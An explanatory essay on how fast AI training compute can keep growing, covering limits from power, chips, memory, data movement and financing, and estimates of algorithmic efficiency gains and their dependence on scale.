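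Lohn and Musser assumed that developers would rent Google's AI chips at the prices of the time and run them at full speed. The largest model would then cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. If price-performance doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP 11 months later. They also calculated that, if the trend continued, training one model would take every GPU in every data center for three years by the end of 2025. The trend therefore had to break within two or three years, and they thought it might already have broken.

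They were right about that. If the trend had continued from their estimate for the end of 2021, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 900 times as much as Grok 4. But they also concluded that future progress would depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on more compute. This didn't follow from their calculation, because compute could keep growing quickly after the old trend ended. The doubling time lengthened from 3.4 months to about five months, still much shorter than the two years of the old Moore's law pace. GPT-4 appeared 14 months after their report, with an estimated 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3.

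It was also easy to read too much into later signs of a slowdown. In December 2023, CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* correctly reported that the compute used to train the largest models was growing more slowly than in the 2010s, and added that demand for such models seemed to be weakening. But Google released Gemini Ultra that same month, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4 used ten times as much 19 months later.

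Epoch AI's 2022 forecast was too low, even though Epoch expected growth to last. It repeated Carey's analysis with a doubling time of six months and found that growth at that pace could continue for another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly hardware improved. It gave the shortest period a weight of 75 percent. Its simulations then projected that the largest training run in 2025 would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 took about six times the central projection and more than three times the upper bound. Unless the estimate for Grok 4 is several times too high, developers scaled up faster than even these relatively optimistic forecasters thought likely.

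## How long the supply of machines can keep growing

The 2022 forecast extrapolated from past trends in spending and hardware. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) instead estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data one developer could obtain by the end of the decade. It then calculated how large a training run each of these would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
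|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, given all the constraints. Growth of fourfold a year from the largest runs of 2024 would lead to about the same figure, so the trend could last the decade if somebody spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Power seemed likely to run short first, followed by chips. The 2030 figure is 400 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4 in July 2025. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from that point, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in spring 2029.

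The estimate for data was the least certain. The indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text without duplicates, some 30 times as much as the largest known training set. If developers used all of it and enlarged their models in proportion, training compute would grow by a factor of 30 × 30 = 900, and they would run out of text at about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video might each add as much material as text. Models can also generate training data for other models, but a speculative estimate is that producing good enough data would take about as much compute as the training itself, so a shortage of data would double the demand for machines.

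### Power and construction

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large as Llama 3's, but it doesn't need 5,000 times the power. Llama 3's roughly 16,000 chips required 27 megawatts (MW), counting cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, shorter number formats to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed is then

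27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

or nearly 6 gigawatts (GW). All the data centers in the United States were using about 20 GW at the time. Later estimates are similar or higher. In a paper with EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection from April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW, more than any existing industrial site.

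Developers can afford the electricity. Even paying for new gas-fired power plants would add only about 20 percent to the cost of their H100 chips. By 2030 it would add 40 percent, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. The grid, however, is slow to expand. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, new power plants have recently waited five years on average for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, so a company may save time by putting its own plant next to the data center.

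So far, companies have built faster than those delays suggest. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centers can take two years or less to build. In November 2026 the largest by power was New Carlisle in Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 does more computing with slightly less power. Epoch AI found that since mid-2024 the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing every seven. Since 1/7 − 1/10 is about 1/23, the sites' energy efficiency must have doubled about every 23 months. That is 43 percent a year, close to the 40 percent that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports for AI hardware.

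Published plans imply slower growth. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centers, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Starting from New Carlisle's current power, that is one doubling in about 16 months. But the list can't show every site that will matter by then. If a company can build in under two years, construction may not yet have started on the site that will be largest in late 2028.

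Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a more general reason to expect a slowdown. Developers can scale up in steps, for example tenfold at a time, and check whether each step was worthwhile before they commit to the next. These steps take longer as they get larger. Developers once needed only to rent some computers, but later they had to order tens of thousands of GPUs, and now they need new data centers and more chip factories. If a tenfold step takes one year, compute grows tenfold a year. If it takes two years, growth falls to 3.2-fold a year, and if it takes three, to 2.2-fold. A company can avoid part of the delay by starting the next site before it has results from the last one, but then it risks ten times as much money before it knows whether the last step worked.

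A developer short of power at one site can divide a training run among several, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. The amount of data the sites must exchange limits such a run more than the distance between them. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fiber connecting the main US data centers, and each training step needs two circuits. A 300-day run therefore has time for about 240 million steps, enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP. With one of the best network switches of 2024 at each site, the data exchange would limit a run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that using many better switches in parallel would raise this limit to at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP, at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

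### Packaging and memory

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins them on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Leading AI chips use CoWoS, a packaging process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic.

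Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025, while the 2024 study had assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Demand has still stayed ahead. An analyst quoted by Parekh in the newsletter *AI* estimated in August 2026 that CoWoS production was about 30 percent short of demand. If capacity keeps roughly doubling every year, it would take about six months to reach that level of demand.

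Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had effectively sold out, and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Each new generation of chips also needs more memory, and Nvidia's B300 has about twice as much as the earlier H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

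These shortages raise prices and delay deliveries, but manufacturers can relieve them by building more of the same equipment. The supply of advanced logic chips may be a harder problem later. AI chips took about 12 percent of that supply in 2025, so their share could double about three times before they used all of it, which would happen in 2028 if it doubled every year. One industry can take over most of a production line, and Apple reportedly bought about 90 percent of TSMC's output of 3-nanometre chips in 2023. But once AI companies have outbid the makers of phones and computers, they can only get more wafers from new factories. TSMC's wafer capacity grew by 8 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, and Epoch AI thought that much higher investment might raise this to 27 percent.

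### Moving data between chips

Even with unlimited chips and power, a single training run couldn't grow forever, because chips training the same model have to exchange results. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a three-month run can get before these exchanges become a serious problem.

Most of a training run consists of multiplying grids of numbers, and splitting that work among more chips gives each chip a smaller piece. Multiplying two square grids with d numbers on each side takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data traffic only to a quarter, so each operation requires twice as much traffic. As the pieces shrink, moving the data eventually takes longer than the arithmetic, and the chips have to wait for data.

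In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, runs on H100s become inefficient at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. They counted a run as inefficient once each chip did less than 80 percent of the work it could sustain alone. Better connections between chips would raise this limit, but raising it by much would take both faster links and shorter delays.

| Hardware | Where efficiency begins to suffer (FLOP) |
|---|---|
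| H100s with ordinary connections | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 10^29 |
| Every chip linked as fast as those in one server | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

Nvidia has already moved some way towards the faster links by connecting chips in groups of 72 instead of eight.

Past the point where efficiency suffers, a developer can still make a run larger by adding chips, though each one contributes less. Delays eventually set an absolute limit, known as the latency wall. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains it with a model of 120 layers. In each training step, the data passes forwards and backwards through every layer, with two multiplications per layer each way. That makes 480 multiplications that must happen one after another. Each involves a delay of about 9 microseconds, however many chips share the work, so a step takes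 at least

480 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds

About 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 7 × 10^15 tokens. The usual rule of 20 tokens per weight gives a model with roughly 360 trillion weights, which would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train.

Both limits rise with the square of the training time, because a longer run allows a larger model as well as more data. Extending the run from three months to nine would therefore raise the point where inefficiency begins from 2 × 10^28 FLOP to about 2 × 10^29, the size that the 2024 study described as possible by 2030.

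The most promising way to raise the limits is to process more tokens in each training step, so that a model needs fewer steps. Beyond a certain number of tokens, called the critical batch size, adding more improves each step very little. Nobody has published good evidence on how fast the critical batch size grows in the largest models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cautiously assumed slow growth. When they used a faster rate from research by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the efficient limit rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which they considered rather optimistic. The limit could be only a few years away or too distant to matter. Cost may stop developers first, since a training run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

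### How long a run can last

Longer runs ease the limits on power, chips and data movement, but a run can also be too long to be worthwhile. Suppose a company has fixed the release date of its next model and is deciding when to start training. An earlier start gives it more computing time but commits it to older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that better methods triple what a developer gets from each operation every year, and that price-performance improves 1.35-fold. Together these make a dollar's worth of computing about four times as useful (3 × 1.35 = 4.05). A run that lasts L years then achieves an amount proportional to

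L / 4.05^L

This is greatest when L = 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.72 years (8.6 months). The same formula gives the developer's loss from choosing a different length.

| Length of the run | Result compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A company loses little by training for a year, because results change rather little near the best length. The best length also depends on the assumed rates. If methods improved only twofold a year, it would be about 12 months, and if they improved sixfold, it would be less than six months.

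The longest runs should reach this limit in about May 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Training time would then stop growing 1.4-fold a year. Yearly growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4), and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading runs over more clusters. Epoch AI thinks that developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress, so they needn't delay a run to wait for a larger budget.

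### The chips that other companies use

For now, the leading developers can add chips faster than the world produces them, because others still use most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the developers' share. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million worldwide, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running. The two companies together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the capacity in operation. Even with xAI and the leading AI divisions of Google and Meta included, the share was probably less than half.

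OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined share of 20 percent and that both growth rates continue. Their share then grows by a third each year:

after 2.5 years: 20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

after 5 years: 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

After that, the two companies can't expand their stock of chips much faster than the world's supply grows. They could also reach that limit sooner. If growth in the world's stock settled at 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for newly sold chips, while the two companies kept quadrupling theirs, they would hold 80 percent of the world's stock in about three years.

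To keep quadrupling their compute after that, the leading developers would need the world's production of computing power to quadruple every year. Computing power per dollar would grow about 1.5-fold a year, so spending would have to grow 2.7-fold. If the world spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to spend about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of its current annual economic output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise the leading developers' compute would keep growing, but more slowly.

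Developers will also have to pay to get the remaining chips from other users, many of whom have long contracts. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and the price of renting GPUs rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. But developers can also shift computing in their own data centers from experiments to their largest training runs. OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its spending on research computing in 2024, so it could make its largest run several times larger without buying anything, by running fewer experiments.

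### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They long paid for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Since early 2023, that cash flow has grown about 23 percent a year, while their capital spending has grown about 70 percent a year. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow in about the third quarter of that year.

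Oracle had already passed that point, and Amazon was close to it. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year (The Next Web, 2026). On the June trends, Alphabet would pass the point in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. These dates are extrapolated from past growth and don't allow for what the new data centers might earn.

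A company that passes this point can still be profitable. All five were in June, partly because companies deduct a data center's cost from profits gradually over its useful life. But a company in this position has to use its savings or raise outside money to keep increasing its spending. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* mentions that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds.

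Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt of data center capacity costs up to $50 billion. At the top price, the 6 GW needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $300 billion. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck because of this cost. Epoch AI disagrees in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), at least about the near future, and uses Anthropic as its example. In November 2025, when Anthropic's sales were running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion building program. Investors have since lent nearly that much.

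Most of the money, $34.5 billion, is for Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the machines, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of that $30 billion, but demanded 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's protection and is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company renting them stops paying.

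The example shows that a fast-growing company can borrow several times its annual revenue, but it is weaker evidence that the whole industry can keep doing so. Broadcom and Google also profit from the AI boom, so if demand for AI fell sharply, they would lose sales just as their guarantees came due. The sums are also small, since $50 billion would cover only a few weeks of the industry's spending at $1 trillion a year.

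Financial analysts expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus is then about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion for each year through 2030. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the companies would buy

(1.2 / 0.777) × 1.49^4 ≈ 7.6

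times as much new computing in 2030 as in 2026. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, they would buy 39 times as much. These forecasts have recently been much too low, however. The consensus for 2026 alone rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* extends the same reasoning past 2030. It argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that without that success it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining compute. A rough calculation gives a similar date. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If budgets stopped growing in 2029 and only price-performance improved, at 1.49-fold a year, another 10,000-fold increase would take 23 years, until 2052.

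## How far better algorithms lower the requirement

The date of 2052 applies if developers keep using the methods of 2029. If better methods also cut the operations needed for a given result to a third every year, a fixed budget would achieve about 4.5 times (1.49 × 3) as much each year as the year before. The equivalent of another 10,000-fold increase would then take about six years instead of 23. Researchers disagree about whether methods improve that fast and whether they would keep improving if compute stopped growing.

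### Holding performance fixed

A paper on a new AI method usually reports a higher score on some test, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method rather than extra compute. Scores are also hard to compare. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out that a five-point gain from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy is much more impressive than one from 89 to 94 percent. They therefore fixed one level of performance and tracked how much compute the most efficient known method needed to reach it.

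"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports how much compute later networks, when retrained, needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network that had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of test images. By 2019, EfficientNet needed only a 44th of AlexNet's compute, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as much arithmetic. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

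The figure of 44 depends on counting all 90 of AlexNet's training passes. AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and counting only those would have reduced the gain to 30.

Gains on this scale have also occurred outside neural networks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on satisfiability problems, which ask whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. These problems are a classic case of the combinatorial explosion. Programs from 2019 running on computers from about 1999 solved roughly as many of them as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019, so better methods had helped about as much as better computers over those two decades. Progress varies greatly between problems, however, and many families of algorithms have hardly improved.

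To see how quickly such gains add up, take a task that needs 1,000 units of compute today. If the requirement falls threefold each year, after four years the task needs

1,000 / 3^4 = 1,000 / 81 ≈ 12 units

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 500 | 250 | 63 |
| Threefold | 333 | 111 | 12 |
| Sixfold | 167 | 28 | 0.8 |

After four years, the reductions from twofold and sixfold yearly rates differ by a factor of 81, so an error in the yearly rate can greatly change the estimate.

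### Estimates for language models

Ho and colleagues didn't retrain old language models. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, took the scaling law from Hoffmann's team, and let a model's weights (N) and training tokens (D) count for more every year:

effective N = N × e^(nt)

effective D = D × e^(dt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and the team fitted the rates n and d to the data. Effective compute counts better methods as though they were extra machines. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (n + d) years. The team estimated this doubling time at 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, roughly two- to sixfold a year.

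If the trend held throughout the nine years to 2023, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it still contributed more. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 percent of the performance improvement to compute. They also warned that no comparison in their data showed an efficiency gain anywhere near 22,000-fold.

Anson Ho has since become more critical of the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he explains that the estimate assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could severely bias the result, perhaps making progress look nine times as fast as it was. Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

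Other estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into one of about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Ho's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two- and 50-fold. His estimate is higher partly because it includes training after pretraining, for which there are hardly any public data.

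OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this one comparison that training efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

### Which innovations saved compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern language model of 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. For three innovations that were hard to test on a small model, they relied on earlier studies.

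| Innovation | Saving in compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold | Experiment |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting the weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold | Experiment |
| Rotary encoding of each word's position | 1.44-fold | Experiment |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside the layers | 1.17-fold | Experiment |
| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05-fold | Experiment |
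| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token | up to 2-fold | Earlier studies |
| Better ways of splitting text into tokens | 1.68-fold | Earlier studies |
| Better training text | up to 3-fold | Earlier studies |

The savings also overlapped. When the team replaced four components with older versions at once, the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as the altered one, although multiplying the separate savings predicted 3.55. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

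The largest change was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, to the Transformer of 2017, which processes the tokens of a passage together. In small-scale tests, a modern Transformer with all the tested improvements needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the target error. Even with generous allowances for innovations from earlier studies, the total reduction in compute was less than 100-fold.

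### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's error fell faster as compute increased. With C as the training compute and 1.9 as the error that no model can remove, the fitted lines were

LSTM: error − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: error − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

Setting the two errors equal gives the compute that a Transformer needs to match a given LSTM.

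| Compute used by the LSTM (FLOP) | Saving from switching to a Transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7-fold |
| 10^18 | 26-fold |
| 10^20 | 93-fold |
| 10^22 | 340-fold |

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the saving. For the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team estimated a 352-fold saving from the Transformer. Another 3.7-fold came from the discovery by Hoffmann's team that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. This saving also grows at large scales. All the other innovations in the calculation contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two that depend on size account for 88 percent of the total.

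If most savings appear only in large models, small developers gain much less from new methods than large ones do. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have provided. Researchers may also overlook a valuable method because it helps little, or even hurts, in a small experiment.

More importantly for the argument that progress must slow, better methods would then not be an independent way to make up for slow machines. Part of the measured yearly gain would come from using the same inventions in ever larger training runs, and would disappear if the runs stopped growing. The 2.6-fold saving that doesn't depend on scale works out to only about 17 percent a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. A new architecture as important as the Transformer could still bring a large saving,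 but nobody can plan when one will arrive.

The measured rate also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains about 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage, with no yearly gain, when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

The study's weak point is that all its training runs used less than 10^18 FLOP, yet it projects their results to runs more than 10,000 times as large. Even with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The team also admits that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as large Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about a sevenfold saving, but they used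 a formula in which every kind of network improves with size at the same rate, so they could hardly have detected an advantage that grows with size.

Ho thinks scale explains part of the rapid progress and better training data explains the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by training models with the published methods and public text collections of different years. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better model designs over the same period cut it 3.7-fold. Both together cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

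These figures may be too low for leading developers, because the largest run was tiny by current standards and some designs help only in large training runs. But the benefit of filtered text may shrink in large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. Most of the text collections were also selected from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve the text.

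Models can also learn from other models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute, but somebody had to train BERT first. Learning from existing models therefore reduces the compute needed to catch up with the best one more than the compute needed to surpass it.

### The price of running a model

The price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster than the compute needed to train one. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a fall of more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024 for models that match GPT-3.5 on MMLU, or about 17-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures range from nine- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

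Such prices fall for several reasons besides better algorithms. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, separated them by looking at open-weight models, which any company can run. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of computing. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all the cheapest models for their performance, and 4.6-fold among the open ones. Hardware became about 1.43 times cheaper each year, which leaves

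4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2

for better algorithms. The remaining factor of 1.15 the study attributes to shrinking profit margins. On a mathematics test the total fall was much steeper, at 11.7-fold, but the algorithmic part was nearly the same. These estimates cover only April 2024 to November 2025, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

An algorithmic gain of 3.2 is close to the estimates for training, but they measure different things. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving per run takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The price per answer can therefore fall while the cost of training rises.

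### What developers did with the savings

A rebound effect occurs when people respond to greater efficiency by using more of a resource, so that total use falls less than expected or even rises. AI training in the 2020s looks like a strong case. If methods improved threefold a year, developers could have matched the previous year's models each year with a third of the compute. Instead they used five times as much compute as the year before, which, combined with the better methods, increased their effective compute 15-fold a year.

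*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates the energy and materials needed for 234 AI models. Energy use per training run grew exponentially from 2012 to 2025, even though chips and methods became more efficient. Developers also used more chips, and each chip took more resources to make. GPT-4 took an estimated 33 gigawatt-hours to train.

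The same pattern appears when people use finished models. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching any fixed score fell. If computing gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, setting a record costs ten times as much as before. On the science questions, performance improved only about half as fast when the study held the cost of running the test constant.

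This evidence doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Competing developers might have bought as many chips as they could afford even if methods had not improved, and Morand and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with a rebound. Efficiency also doesn't always increase total use. Computing in data centers grew enormously between 2012 and 2018, but their energy use rose by only about 5 percent as work moved to more efficient sites.

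The rebound shows that the growing demand for compute is partly a choice. Better algorithms reliably reduce the compute needed to match last year's performance. Total demand rises because developers prefer to use the saved compute to improve performance further, and they could stop without losing the performance they already have.

### Can small budgets catch up?

If every further gain takes more and more compute, a developer with a small budget might eventually come close to the leaders. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. They compare a leader whose budget keeps growing with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training. Their calculation makes the following assumptions:

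- Both developers train models to predict text of the same unchanging kind, and a lower error means a more capable model.
- The error is 1.7 + 1,070 / C^0.155, where C is effective compute.
- Hardware gives everyone 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective.
- The leader also starts with $1,000, but multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year.

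At the start, $1,000 buys about 10^20 FLOP. The meek developer's effective compute then grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The formula gives these results, leaving out the 1.7 that neither can remove:

| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Leader's error | Meek developer's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
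| 5 | $580,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the gap between the budgets keeps widening. After ten years the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as the meek developer but has hardly any error left to remove, while the meek developer is still improving. With an older scaling law, in which error falls more slowly, the difference peaks after about ten years.

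People who only want to run a model should catch up sooner. When inference gets ten times cheaper, they can afford to run a model ten times as large, which normally takes 100 times as much compute to train. Test results for cheap models fit this prediction reasonably well, but the evidence on small training budgets is inconclusive.

The assumption that everyone gets the full benefit of better algorithms is doubtful because it conflicts with later findings on scale by the same three researchers and their colleagues. Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year comes from training runs closer in size to what $1,000 buys. If the meek developer improves at that rate and the leader still gets 2.8-fold, the difference still shrinks eventually, but much more slowly, and after ten years it is 0.24 instead of 0.09.

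The calculation also fits recent results for the leader poorly. If it starts in 2017, when $1,000 was a leading budget by the paper's estimate, the leader's error should now be falling by less than 0.01 a year. But OpenAI's error in predicting code has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. The comparison is loose because the formula describes mixed text rather than code, but it doesn't suggest that the leaders have almost no room left to improve.

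Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and artificially generated data. Both can teach a model things that human text doesn't contain, so the error in predicting such text no longer limits what there is to learn. A small difference in error can also accompany a large difference in ability. Learning arithmetic, for example, barely lowers the error, because only a few words in a large body of text depend on it. As Gwern argued about chess and trading, a slightly better player can also win a contest nearly every time.

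## What slower growth would mean for AI research

The estimate of six years for another 10,000-fold gain assumed that methods would keep improving threefold a year after budgets stopped growing. That may be too hopeful, because researchers need compute to find better methods. Before a developer uses a new idea in a large model, someone usually has to test it by training smaller models with and without it. A shortage of machines would therefore slow the research behind future models as well as the training of the next one.

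### The compute behind a finished model

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, but this estimate covered only one company in one year. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

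| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

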